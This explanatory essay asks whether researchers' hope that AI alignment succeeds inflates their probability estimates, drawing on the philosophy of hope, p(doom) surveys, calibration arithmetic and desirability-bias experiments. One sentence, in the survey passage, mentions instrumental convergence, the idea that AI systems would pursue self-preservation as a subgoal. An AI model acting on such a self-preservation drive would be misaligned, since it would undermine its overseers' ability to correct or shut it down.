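# Does hoping that AI alignment succeeds distort probability estimates?

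## What would it mean for hope to distort a probability?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Alignment succeeds if advanced systems do so and no catastrophe follows from misaligned goals. Most people who work on the problem want it to succeed, and many of them also estimate the probability that it will. Wanting success might raise their estimates, and the general question of whether hope has this effect is an old one. Schopenhauer thought that hope generally makes what we wish for seem probable.

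Suppose two researchers have read the same papers and seen the same experiments, and this shared evidence supports a 30% chance of alignment success. One researcher estimates 30%, while the other, who strongly hopes for success, estimates 45%.

### Hope, optimism and wishful thinking

A credence is the probability a person actually assigns to a claim, and it can differ from the number they state. If the hopeful researcher holds 30% but says 45% to keep up her team's morale, she misstates her credence without changing it. Some stated numbers may not reflect any firm credence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that people who estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe are "really just making a wild guess".

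Hope differs from credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hope* (2017), the standard account among philosophers is that hoping for something means wanting it and believing it possible. This account sets no minimum probability, so a patient can hope for a miraculous cure without expecting one. Many philosophers add another condition, such as attention or feeling, because one person can hope while another despairs even when both want the same thing and think it equally likely.

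Optimism concerns what a person expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two senses of the word. In the first, an optimist wants an outcome and thinks it more likely than not. In the second, an optimist wants it and thinks it more likely than the evidence leads other people to think. Both researchers think failure is more likely than success, so neither is an optimist in the first sense, but the one who puts success at 45% is an optimist in the second. Optimism is unwarranted only when a person's expectation is higher than the evidence supports, so someone who puts success at 80% when the evidence supports 80% has made no mistake.

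Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, use "wishful thinking", which psychologists also call the desirability bias, for optimism that a desire has inflated. They warn that overoptimism alone is no evidence of it, because overoptimism can have other causes. A gambler may expect a roulette number because it has not come up for a while, and people may underrate their risk of a disease because nobody has told them what makes a person vulnerable. The 45% in the example is unwarranted by construction, but it is wishful only if wanting success produced the extra 15 points. The researcher might instead have generalised too freely from one good year in her own laboratory. Wishful thinking can also make an estimate more accurate, as when desire raises a gloomy person's estimate from 20% to the warranted 30%.

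Motivated reasoning is the broader notion, covering any reasoning in which a wish for some conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence, whether or not the conclusion is a forecast. For example, people who did well on a test tend to rate it as more valid. A motivated reader of alignment research might pick apart the discouraging papers, skim the encouraging ones, and reach 45% that way. A desire might also shift a guess directly, without any reasoning.

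Krizan and Windschitl restrict the term "wishful thinking" to outcomes that the forecaster does not expect to influence, such as the weather on a wedding day. Alignment researchers expect to influence whether alignment succeeds, at least slightly. A high estimate from one of them could partly reflect a plan to work hard, and whether it is too high depends on how much that work will achieve. Applying findings about card draws and football matches to alignment requires allowing for this difference.

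### The size of the shift

Odds measure how far a belief has moved better than percentage points do, and log odds are better still, because an influence of a given strength changes the log odds by the same amount whatever the starting probability. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so for a probability p of success, the log odds are ln(p/(1−p)).

| | Probability | Odds | Log odds |
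|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence supports | 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| What the hopeful researcher says | 45% | 0.82 | −0.20 |
| Shift | +15 points | × 1.91 | +0.65 |

The hopeful researcher has nearly doubled the odds. An experimental result would justify the same shift if it were 1.9 times as likely when alignment is going to succeed as when it is going to fail. The same shift of 0.65 in log-odds would take somebody from 5% to about 9%, or from 50% to about 66%, so a bias of constant strength looks small in percentage points near 0% or 100%. Whether hope actually shifts log-odds by a constant amount is an empirical question; the log-odds scale only makes such shifts easy to compare.

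### Why p(doom) is not one minus alignment success

Much of the public argument about AI risk uses another number, p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Its definition varies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed three estimates together. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, with no date given. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a collection of such estimates, says the published numbers are answers to at least four different questions. A widely used survey question, reproduced in Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence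 at 10%* (2026), is about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and has no time limit.

Even with a fixed definition, a 45% chance of alignment success does not imply a 55% chance of doom, because humanity could survive in other ways. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four routes to survival. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity could ban the research. Powerful systems could have goals that keep them from destroying us, which is the alignment route. Or people could reliably detect and disable systems with destructive goals. Doom requires all four to fail, so p(doom) is the product of their chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier routes having failed. The paper's "alignment fan" gives the routes 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chances of success,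 so p(doom) is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%, even though alignment has a 50% chance of failing.

Suppose the two researchers both accept the alignment fan's figures for the other three routes, and that their 30% and 45% are the chances that alignment works once powerful AI exists. The same formula then gives p(doom) values of about 30% and 24% respectively, so a 15-point disagreement about alignment produces a difference of less than 7 points in p(doom).

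Doom is also possible if alignment succeeds. An AI system that does exactly what its user intends can help a user who intends mass murder, and many people count that as doom. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their alignment route to require goals that prevent the destruction of humanity, which is a stricter condition than obedience. Because doom and alignment failure can each occur without the other, a survey of p(doom) measures belief in alignment success only indirectly.

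### What the error would cost

An inflated estimate would matter most to somebody choosing between funding alignment research and slowing AI development. Imagine a funder who will support continued development and fund alignment research if alignment has at least a 40% chance of success, and who will otherwise campaign for a slowdown. Advice from the researcher who estimates 30% and the one who estimates 45% would lead the funder to opposite decisions on the same evidence. People are already debating a slowdown. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Cappelen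 and colleagues argue that safety work may also make a ban less likely, because it prevents accidents that might persuade people to impose one. The funder also needs to know how much another million dollars would raise the chance of success, and the two researchers could agree about that even though their estimates of the chance itself differ.

### Why one forecast cannot expose the error

The outcome would not show which researcher was right. If alignment succeeds, the hopeful researcher will have given that outcome 1.5 times the probability her colleague did, and if it fails, her colleague will have given that outcome about 1.3 times the probability she did. Both considered either outcome possible, so neither result would refute either estimate, and 30% would still be the right reading of the evidence even if alignment succeeded.

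The outcome may also be too remote to keep people's optimism in check. Krizan and Windschitl point out that forecasts, unlike many other judgments, often face a "moment of truth", and that people may curb their optimism as it approaches, partly to avoid disappointment. No date is set for finding out whether alignment has succeeded.

Checking many resolved forecasts can reveal the distortion. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% probability happen. Suppose the hopeful researcher assigns 45% to each of 100 unrelated events that she wants to happen, and the evidence supports 30% for each. About 30 will happen. Chance typically moves that count by about 4.6 (one standard deviation), so the 45 she expects is more than three standard deviations too high, and the error is clear. With ten events, she would expect 4.5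 and about 3 would happen. That gap is about one standard deviation, which is too small to support a conclusion.

The scorer also has to separate the events the forecaster wanted from those she dreaded. Suppose the same push of 0.65 in log-odds raises her estimates for events she wants and lowers them for events she dreads. Among the events she rates at 45%, the wanted ones will happen about 30% of the time and the dreaded ones about 61%. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is close to 45%, so she looks very well calibrated.

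Short-run forecasts about AI can be checked against outcomes. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast for the best 2026 score on a set of hard programming tasks was 14%, and results soon after the survey suggested that this was much too low. Such records show the direction of forecasters' errors, but they can't connect those errors to wishes unless someone also recorded what the forecasters wanted. They also concern what AI can do, not whether it will be aligned.

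### Three explanations of one correlation

Suppose a survey found that researchers who hope more also give alignment better odds. At least three different histories would produce that pattern.

Hope may raise a person's credence in the outcome they hope for, which is wishful thinking in the strict sense. If so, more hope without new evidence should raise their estimate. Hopeful people should also overestimate the probability of outcomes they want, but be no less accurate than others on questions in which they have no stake.

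Believing that success is likely may make people more hopeful. A researcher reads a promising result, comes to think success more likely, and only then starts to hope, or changes jobs to work on alignment. Krizan and Windschitl mention voters who switch their preference towards the candidate they expect to win. If hope follows belief in this way, good evidence should raise the estimate first and hope afterwards, a change in hope alone should not change the estimate, and hopeful people should be as well calibrated as anyone else.

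Or a third factor may raise both hope and the probability estimate. It could be trait optimism, a general disposition to expect good things, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. If so, the hopeful researcher will also be too optimistic about matters she does not care about, and the correlation will shrink among people of similar temperament. The third factor could also be evidence. Somebody who has seen encouraging unpublished results has good reason both to hope and to estimate 45%. In that case the correlation doesn't reflect an error, and it should shrink once everybody has seen the same results.

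Differences in evidence are hard to rule out by asking how much people know, because equally well-informed people may know different things. In an example from Krizan and Windschitl, one voter may have learned that a candidate is thoughtful and another that he is impetuous, and either fact affects both how much they like him and how well they expect him to do. A similar problem arises in Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Experts who knew the idea better were somewhat less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Reading about the idea may have made them more worried, or they may have read about it because they were already worried.

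The explanations can also be true at the same time. A good result raises credence, the higher credence allows hope, and the hope then raises credence a little more than the result justifies.

Random assignment is the cleanest way to separate the effect of hope on people's estimates from the effects of their earlier beliefs and temperament. If an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which participants will gain from an outcome, any average difference between the groups' estimates beyond chance comes from the assignment. Nobody can do this with alignment itself. Almost every researcher already wants it to succeed, so even a study without random assignment would find little variation in desire. An experimenter could vary how much time people spend picturing success, or pay them according to the answer to a narrower question, but each of these captures only part of hoping for alignment.

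An outside benchmark, such as a deck with a known share of winning cards or a long record of resolved forecasts, shows how far off an estimate is, which is enough to tell a well-informed optimist from a mistaken one. But when every question concerns something the forecaster wants, a benchmark can't separate hope from an optimistic temperament, since both would push her estimates too high. The running example assumes a benchmark of 30%, but no one has such a figure for alignment.

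The remaining option is to ask the same people every month how much they hope alignment succeeds and what probability they give it, and to see which answer changes first. This rules out a stable temperament as the explanation, because something constant cannot explain a change within one person. But news could still affect both answers. An encouraging result might raise a researcher's hopes the same afternoon and her estimate a week later, once she has read the paper properly. Because her hope rose first, it would look like the cause of her higher estimate, although the result had produced both changes.

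## Can someone hope for an outcome without thinking it more likely?

On the standard account, hoping for an outcome requires only wanting it and believing it possible, so a person can hope for it without raising her estimate of its probability. Any increase would have to come from the desire itself or from what hopeful people tend to do, such as picturing the outcome, planning around it or avoiding bad news.

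### The case for separation

Someone can say that she hopes for a cure for every variant of the coronavirus but is not at all hopeful about it. Kwong (2022) points out in *How to theorize about Hope* that this is neither contradictory nor redundant, and concludes that hoping and being hopeful are different. Hoping is about the outcome, while being hopeful means feeling good about its chances. A prisoner hours from execution can hope for a pardon while knowing that governors almost never grant one. A city dweller who cannot direct a tourist to a shop can sincerely hope the tourist finds it without having considered how likely that is.

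Kwong holds that even being hopeful does not require a high estimate. A woman who believes that the odds in a prize draw are good may still feel gloomy because she thinks she always has bad luck, though she may not quite believe the odds apply to her. The philosopher Adrienne Martin gives a better example, which Milona (2020) sets out in detail in *Philosophy of Hope*. Two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, join a drug trial. They want a cure equally, and both accept that their chance of one is below 1%. Alan says he hopes for a cure but keeps stressing how small the chance is, and he has joined mainly to help future patients. Bess says that the bare possibility of a cure keeps her going. Philosophers disagree about what Bess has that Alan lacks, but Martin, Milona and Kwong all accept that the two can give the same odds.

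Jackson (2022) states in *Faith, Hope, and Justification* that hope is compatible with any credence above 0 and below 1. Faith is different, she thinks, because a person should give it up if counterevidence lowers their credence to about 0.1. So the alignment researcher who puts the chance of success at 30% can hope for it as strongly as her colleague who puts it at 45%, and could still do so at 3%.

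These arguments show that strong hope and a low estimate can go together, but not that the combination is common or that it lasts. Martin stipulates that Bess accepts the doctors' figure, whereas a real patient with the same hope might raise her estimate to 5% a month later. Hope could tend to raise estimates even though the two are distinct, just as tiredness tends to make people irritable even though many tired people are good company.

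### How wanting could affect the estimate

Milona thinks wishful thinking is the real danger of hope, and he has a reason to expect hope to be riskier than plain wanting. In *Finding Hope* (2019), he argues that when someone hopes for an outcome, the belief that it is possible directly shapes the desire for it. His example is Cynthia, who wants a slice of pie after dinner and assumes she will get one. Then she learns that the restaurant often runs out. Now she hopes for pie, and the uncertainty changes how her desire works, so she tries to catch the waiter before the other diners do. A person in despair may also want something and agree that it is possible, but the belief no longer affects the desire.

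Milona suggests that because belief and desire are so closely connected in hope, the desire may in turn raise the probability estimate. He calls this an empirical claim and says he knows of no data for or against it. If he is right, among people who want an outcome equally, those who hope for it should overestimate its chances more than those who despair of it. An experiment that varies only how much people want something would not test this.

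Milona also uses the connection between belief and desire to defend hope against Martin's worry that hopeful people lose themselves in fantasy. Milona replies that hopeful people fantasize within the limits of what they believe they can get. For example, a student who hopes for a decent college, and thinks the Ivy League much less likely than a state school, will picture herself at the state school. But this defence works only if her desires don't change her estimates. If wanting an Ivy League place makes it seem more likely to her, she can start picturing herself there instead.

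Luc Bovens thinks that picturing the outcome is part of hoping. A fan of the singer Lana Del Rey who would like her to perform nearby, but hardly ever thinks about it, is not yet hoping for a concert, because hoping requires spending some time imagining the songs or the crowd. In his chapter *Hope* (2021), Bovens argues that hoping makes wishful thinking harder to resist, just as having peanuts within reach makes it harder not to eat them. He suggests that this happens because vivid imagery may blur the line between reality and fantasy, and because people may generalise too far from cases where hope does improve the odds, such as jumping a creek, to cases where it has no effect, such as the weather for a picnic.

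Whether alignment succeeds depends partly on researchers' efforts, so a hopeful researcher can reasonably raise her estimate by as much as her extra effort improves the chance of success, but no further. Bovens offers no data for either cause he proposes, and he accepts that a person can hope and still judge the evidence soberly.

McGeer (2004), in *The Art of Good Hope*, answers an earlier version of Bovens's argument. She agrees that hope can make people overestimate an outcome's chances but denies that it must. People who hope for something they cannot influence need not imagine that they can. They may just stay interested in the future and ready to act if an opportunity comes. McGeer also thinks people cannot live a human life without hope, so she thinks the useful question is how to hope well.

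McGeer's example of hoping badly is Fred Vincy, in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. Fred owes £160 and feels sure that he can pay. He expects a present from his uncle, or a run of luck, or a series of trades that will turn a £40 horse into a £100 one. None of this works out, and the family of the friend who guaranteed the loan has to give up its savings. McGeer calls this wishful hope. Fred's hopes come straight from his desires, with little regard for how the world works, and he waits for somebody else to fulfil them. In good hope, which she calls responsive, people adjust to real constraints and support one another's efforts.

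Most alignment researchers are too busy to share Fred's fault, but they might share that of Nicholas Bulstrode, the banker in the same novel. Bulstrode plans carefully and works hard, but he needs success to prove his own worth. McGeer calls his attitude willful hope, and she thinks that people who have it avoid facing their limitations and rely too much on their own plans.

McGeer's examples are fictional, and she describes her account of how people come to hope in these ways as speculative. Her contrast also cannot settle whether hope distorts estimates, because she defines good hope partly as hope that responds to facts. If a person's hope inflated their forecast, McGeer would count it as hoping badly. In practice, it is hard for people to tell which way they are hoping, since Fred felt sure of himself too.

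Wishful hope in McGeer's sense also differs from wishful thinking, because a person can wait passively for something while judging its chances correctly. The philosopher Katie Stockdale defends some hopes of this kind. In a case of hers that Milona describes, a single Black mother with several jobs may hope for racial and gender equality without having the time or energy to fight for it. The hope may do her good, and she can have it without overrating the odds.

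### What wishful thinking does to justification

Jackson distinguishes having good grounds for a belief from holding the belief because of them. A sports fan may have strong evidence that her team will win the championship but believe it only because she wants it to. Her belief is then unjustified, even though the evidence supports it. Saying that she believes it only because she wants it to be true is a serious criticism, but saying the same of her hope is hardly a criticism at all, since wanting is part of hoping.

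The problem returns if the desire also determines the credence that is part of the hope. An alignment researcher could put success at 30%, exactly what the evidence supports, and still be unjustified if her desire would have led her to say 30% whatever she had read. Jackson describes when an estimate would be at fault, but she does not show how often desire actually sets people's estimates.

Her account does remove one reason for inflating probability estimates. Hope requires only enough evidence to make the outcome a live possibility, so a researcher who corrects her estimate from 45% to 30% has as much right to hope as before. The researcher might still feel that she needs a high estimate to keep working.

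### Acting as if success were likely

In *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004), Philip Pettit observes that many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they try less hard, which makes success even less likely. He thinks hope, in its fullest sense, is a remedy. The hopeful person acts as if the outcome will happen, or has a good chance of happening, even if she believes otherwise.

Pettit compares hope to standard advice for people renovating a house. If the builder has agreed to do the work for $100,000, the advice is to plan everything else as if it will cost $110,000. You use the higher figure when you choose the furniture, without having to believe it, and you keep using it even if the price of some material falls. For Pettit, hope uses a favourable assumption in the same way, which protects people from losing heart and keeps their efforts steady when the evidence becomes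 more or less favourable.

In the renovation case, this assumption is clearly different from a belief. The homeowner can state both figures, and if she had to bet on the final bill, she would use the one she believes. The same test works for a researcher. If she designs her next experiment as if her method will probably work, but tells a funder that it has a 30% chance, she has kept her assumption separate from her credence.

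A researcher may work long hours on something she gives a 10% chance of success because so much depends on it, and her hard work would not show that she secretly believes the chance is higher. Similarly, Pettit notes that a homeowner might reasonably plan for a cost of $110,000 because she dreads an overrun, even if she thinks one unlikely.

Pettit says that hopeful people set their beliefs aside when they act, and can openly admit it. Döring (2014), in *What May I Hope?*, seems to misread him as meaning that hopeful people resolve to believe they will get what they want, which would make hope a kind of self-deception.

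Döring's other objection is stronger. A person who will probably run into debt, and who wants to avoid it, would be foolish to act as if she were certain to avoid it. A sensible person would hope to avoid debt but prepare for it. The danger of acting on a hopeful assumption is easy to miss in the renovation example because the assumption there is cautious. If the homeowner budgets too much, she has money left over, but a hopeful assumption that proves wrong can leave a person unprepared. Pettit could answer that people should use the hopeful assumption only to decide how hard to try, and not to decide whether to buy insurance. But they would then have to keep track of their real estimates to make the second kind of decision.

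People can also hope without acting as if success were likely, the approach Pettit describes. Milona, following Martin, points out that Bess might prepare for her death, to spare her family trouble, while hoping intensely for a cure. So even if Pettit's approach is risky, other ways of sustaining hope may avoid that risk.

The assumption is most likely to affect a person's credence over time. Pettit accepts that a hopeful person may ask others not to take her through the discouraging evidence, because her hope might not survive it. He says this is not self-deception, since she knows what she is doing. But evidence she never hears cannot lower her estimate.

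Suppose a researcher gives alignment a 30% chance of success at the start of the year, and ten new results then appear. Five are encouraging, and each multiplies the odds of success by 1.2. The other five are discouraging, and each divides the odds by 1.2. If she reads all ten, she ends the year at 30%. If she avoids three of the discouraging ones, her odds rise by a factor of 1.2³, or about 1.73, which raises her estimate to about 43%. She responded correctly to every result she read but didn't allow for the ones she avoided.

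Something similar could happen in a group. Pettit thinks that people who work together often agree, in effect, to act as if everyone will contribute and the project will succeed. This helps each of them do their part. But a newcomer to an alignment team might hear her colleagues talk this way and mistake their working assumption for their forecast. She could then raise her own estimate, even though none of her colleagues had changed theirs.

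### Measuring hope and expectation separately

Psychologists' answers to whether people keep hope and expectation apart depend partly on how they define hope. Bury (2017) notes in *The Psychology of Hope* that the leading psychological theories treat hope as confidence in reaching one's goals. Questionnaires built on that definition already include expectation, so a link between their hope scores and optimism is weak evidence on whether hope raises people's estimates.

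In other studies, people use the words "hope" and "optimism" in their own way. When they define the two or describe a time when they felt each, they tend to link hope to outcomes that are more important, less likely and less under their control than those they link to optimism. When they name possible future events, the ones that inspire hope are further away than the ones that inspire optimism, and people associate them with more uncertainty and fear. Alignment success fits this description of hope well. But participants choose their own examples, so the results mainly show which situations they associate with each word.

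Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt (2016), in *Giving hope a sporting chance*, compared hope and optimism about the same kind of outcome. They first studied supporters of football teams near the bottom of the rankings. Among those who cared strongly about their team winning, optimism rose linearly with how likely they thought a win was, while hope followed a curve, rising sharply as soon as a win seemed possible. They found the same pattern among voters in a state election. In his thesis, which includes this work, Bury reports that people rated their hope significantly higher than their optimism when they thought the outcome unlikely.

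These results are about hope itself, not just desire, and they support the philosophers' view that someone can hope for an outcome without thinking it more likely. Strong hope is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks success likely. Alignment researchers may have much more influence over their outcome than football supporters and voters have over theirs, but there is no obvious reason why this would stop them from hoping for a long shot.

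Bury also found that, among people with a large personal stake, hope for an unlikely outcome was associated with more effort towards the goal and more persistence after negative feedback. This suggests that people can keep going while rating their chances as low, which bears on Pettit's worry about losing heart. But the hope may not have caused the persistence, since determined people may both hope more and persist longer.

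Bury and colleagues found that hope and optimism became more alike at higher probabilities. A survey that asks AI researchers how hopeful they are about alignment will therefore partly measure how likely they think success is, especially among those who think it likely. Kwong's distinction suggests it would be better to ask separately how much they want success, how they feel about its chances and what probability they give it.

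None of this rules out an effect of hope on estimates, because two states can be distinct even if one affects the other. In the football study, supporters estimated the likelihoods themselves. If a supporter's team had a 10% chance of winning and her hope led her to put it at 25%, the data would show only her strong hope and the 25% estimate. Hope could have inflated everyone's estimates and still followed a different curve from optimism. Detecting the inflation would require an independent estimate of each team's chances, or an experiment that varied how much people hoped.

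## Does wanting an outcome raise its estimated probability in experiments?

Since the early 1950s, psychologists have run experiments that change what people want and record what they then expect. They usually create the desire with a small prize, so the experiments test the effect of wanting an outcome and do not measure hope. The results depend heavily on the question. When people are asked which outcome will happen, a prize leads many of them to predict the outcome that wins it. When they are asked how probable an outcome is, the prize usually has a much weaker effect, which averages about zero in games of chance.

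### The card-drawing design

In the classic experiment, the experimenter tells a participant what share of a pack of cards is marked, and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose her something. The participant then says whether she expects to draw one. What she could win or lose doesn't affect the draw, so her answer should be the same for winning and losing packs with the same share of marked cards.

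Krizan and Windschitl, in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), describe the first version of the experiment, which the psychologist R. W. Marks ran with children in 1951. When one card in ten was a picture card, almost half the children expected to draw a picture if it would gain them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Two years later F. W. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found a much smaller gap. The undergraduates expected the marked card 61% of the time when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

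These early experiments had two weaknesses. The experimenters knew which packs paid and asked their questions aloud, so their tone could have hinted at an answer. The psychologist Julian Rotter also objected that participants had no need to separate their expectations from their wishes. A child might have said "picture" because they wanted a picture card, even if they knew it was unlikely.

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, tightened the design. They tested 15 students, one at a time, with 30 decks of ten cards. Each deck had two kinds of card, for example Zs and Ys, and each round went as follows:

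1. A screen that only the student could see showed the payoff. Drawing a Z might win her $1, lose her $1 or change nothing. Drawing a Y never changed anything.
2. The experimenter, who did not know the payoff, announced how many of the ten cards were Zs. The number ranged from three to seven.
3. The student predicted which card would come up. A correct prediction earned her 25 cents, whatever the payoff on the card.
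4. The experimenter shuffled the deck, drew a card and put it face down. The student saw no results until all 30 rounds were over.

The researchers rotated the payoffs across students so that each deck was equally often the winning, neutral and losing deck. Students predicted the Z 68.7% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50.0% when it would change nothing, and 38.0% when it would cost them a dollar. Twelve of the 15 students leaned towards the outcome they wanted, and the other three leaned neither way.

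This bias cost the students little. It was largest for decks with five Zs, where both predictions had an even chance of earning the 25 cents, so a student lost nothing by predicting the card she wanted. With four Zs, predicting a Z earned 10 cents on average and predicting a Y earned 15, so a wishful prediction cost five cents.

### The 2007 meta-analysis

Krizan and Windschitl searched for every experiment that varied how desirable an outcome was, asked participants for a prediction, a probability or a bet, and gave them no real control over what happened. They found only 17 reports that qualified. Their criteria exclude a lot of familiar evidence. In 1932, for example, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win the US presidency and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win, but nobody had varied which candidate they wanted.

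| Type of event | Answer | Samples | Participants | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Point prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 (1.89 to 2.71) |
| Games of chance | Probability or confidence | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| Contests and other realistic events | Probability | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |

An odds ratio of 2.26 means that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they wanted to avoid it. A rise from predicting it 40% of the time to 60% would be about that size. The statistic g is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. When Krizan and Windschitl expressed the effects on both kinds of answer about games of chance as odds ratios, the ratio was 2.26 for predictions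 and 1.01 for probabilities, where 1 means no effect. They left Marks's study of children out of the average because its odds ratio, 15.9, was so far from the others.

If Rotter's objection is right, people should show less bias when they have a reason to be accurate. The odds ratio was 2.09 in the experiments that paid participants for accuracy or told them it was important, and 2.31 in the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there were too few experiments to rule out a real one.

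For half the effects on probability estimates in games of chance, people gave lower probabilities to the outcomes they wanted. One study that found the opposite tested a stronger desire than usual. Participants could win a hamburger by drawing the right card out of ten, and the experimenters had made half of them hungry. The hungry participants felt more confident of drawing it (g = 0.40). But hunger may affect people in ways other than increasing their desire for a hamburger, and this was a single study.

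The experiments on realistic events are more relevant to alignment, because participants had to estimate the odds themselves. Their results vary a lot. In two of them, Paul Price randomly split people into dart-throwing teams, let everyone watch one throw by each player, and asked for the chance that one team's player would beat the other's. People rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. William Klein promised participants $15 if a particular person won a ten-round contest at estimating numbers of dots. The prize did not affect their probabilities until they learned who had won the first round, which suggests that they needed some evidence before their hopes could influence their estimates.

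In their own experiment, Krizan and Windschitl had students judge whether a teammate would beat an opponent in 20 trivia categories. The students earned more if the teammate won. They were too optimistic about easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music. Overall, they rated the teammate's chances slightly lower than the opponent's. If people treat alignment as a hard category, wanting it to succeed could lower their estimates.

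Krizan and Windschitl called the evidence that desires affect expectations "surprisingly thin". They found strong and consistent support only in point predictions about games of pure chance.

People lose money if they bet on their wishes, but bets can still make someone with accurate probabilities look like a wishful thinker. In some experiments, participants bet more on cards they wanted, mainly when the odds were even. They may have done so because they didn't want to hedge by betting on a card that would cost them a dollar, which many people may find unlucky or dull.

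### Why predictions show more bias than probabilities

In a card game, someone who knows that four of ten cards are Zs can answer "40%" when asked for the probability of drawing a Z. If she is asked to predict whether the card will be a Z, she has to choose yes or no, and she may choose the outcome she wants because either is possible. Windschitl and colleagues call this biased guessing. In their account, people judge the odds fairly realistically but guess in the direction they want when a prediction feels arbitrary.

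Desire might instead make the evidence look stronger, so that four Zs in ten seem like more when Zs pay. In that case stated probabilities should rise as well. Or people might see the evidence accurately but require less of it before predicting something pleasant. Windschitl and colleagues ran four more experiments to distinguish these explanations. The table gives the main results of the first four of their five experiments, leaving out a repeat of the card game that had much the same result. The last row shows average probabilities, and the other rows show how often people predicted the outcome.

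| Question | Outcome wins $1 | No money at stake | Outcome loses $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which card? (first experiment) | 68.7% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Which answer to an ordinary trivia question? | 57.9% | 54.0% | 52.3% |
| Which answer to a nearly unanswerable one? | 48.3% | 42.5% | 30.8% |
| Which card? (fourth experiment) | 72.3% | 48.2% | 37.7% |
| How likely is each card? (fourth experiment) | 52.8% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

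One trivia question asked whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. Before seeing it, a student might learn that she would win a dollar if the true answer was the blue whale. Vague knowledge about whales is easier to distort than a count of cards, so if desire made evidence look stronger, the bias should have been at least as large here as with the cards. It was small and not statistically significant. The bias reappeared for questions on which almost nobody could have a view, such as whether Andrew Jenkins or Edward Walker invented the lava lamp, as biased guessing predicts. However, the difference in bias between the two kinds of question was not significant, which weakens the support for biased guessing.

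In the fourth experiment, some students predicted a card, and others gave a probability by moving a marker along a line from "definitely Z" to "definitely Y". Changing the payoff from losing a dollar to winning one moved the predictions by 34.6 points and the probabilities by 5.0 points. The smaller effect fell just short of statistical significance, but it may be real. Five points near 50% is a shift of about 0.2 in log odds, less than a third of the hopeful researcher's 0.65. In the fifth experiment, 44 students gave both a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch" for every deck. They favoured the cards they wanted only in their hunches.

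In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues made the comparison using a real college basketball game. They assigned each of 269 students a team by coin toss and promised them a candy bar if it won. The students then watched scenes from the game, stopping with ten seconds left and the white team one point down but in possession. Half were asked which team would win, and the other half which team was more likely to win. Logically these are almost the same question, and both offered the same two answers. Of the first group, 75.4% predicted a win for their own team, while 48.9% of the second group called their own team more likely to win. Among students assigned the white team, the figures were 74.1% and 31.1%.

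Windschitl and colleagues had earlier attributed the difference to answer scales, since a probability scale leaves less room for guessing than a choice between two options. The basketball result counts against this explanation. Park and colleagues think that people hear "which will win?" as a request for a hunch and "which is more likely?" as a request to assess the evidence. To test this, they asked 101 people how they would understand each question from a co-worker. On a five-point scale from assessment to hunch, the prediction question scored 3.34 and the likelihood question 2.88, a modest difference in the expected direction.

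Likelihood judgments were sometimes biased, though. In another experiment, 314 students followed the same obstacle race, in which Hobie stayed narrowly ahead of Cody. Each student was randomly assigned one of the two runners. Students whose runner won would get to rate pictures such as animal memes, and the others would have to write about a time they had lost. Among those assigned to Cody, 82.3% predicted that he would win. When asked who was more likely to win, 44.2% of them chose Cody, compared with 15.3% of the students assigned to Hobie.

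Park and colleagues can't say why likelihood judgments were biased in the race but not in the basketball game. They point out that the race's spectators knew beforehand that they would have to make a forecast, and may have started interpreting the evidence in their runner's favour as it came in. If so, alignment researchers could be prone to the same bias, because they may follow new results for years while expecting people to ask them for a probability.

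### When people lack knowledge

The uncertainty in a card game is aleatory, meaning it comes from chance. Uncertainty about alignment is mostly epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge. Nobody knows how hard the problem is or which methods will work on more powerful systems. The trivia results suggested that missing knowledge leaves little room for wishful predictions unless people know almost nothing. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues found otherwise in six studies that combined the two kinds of uncertainty, reported in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022).

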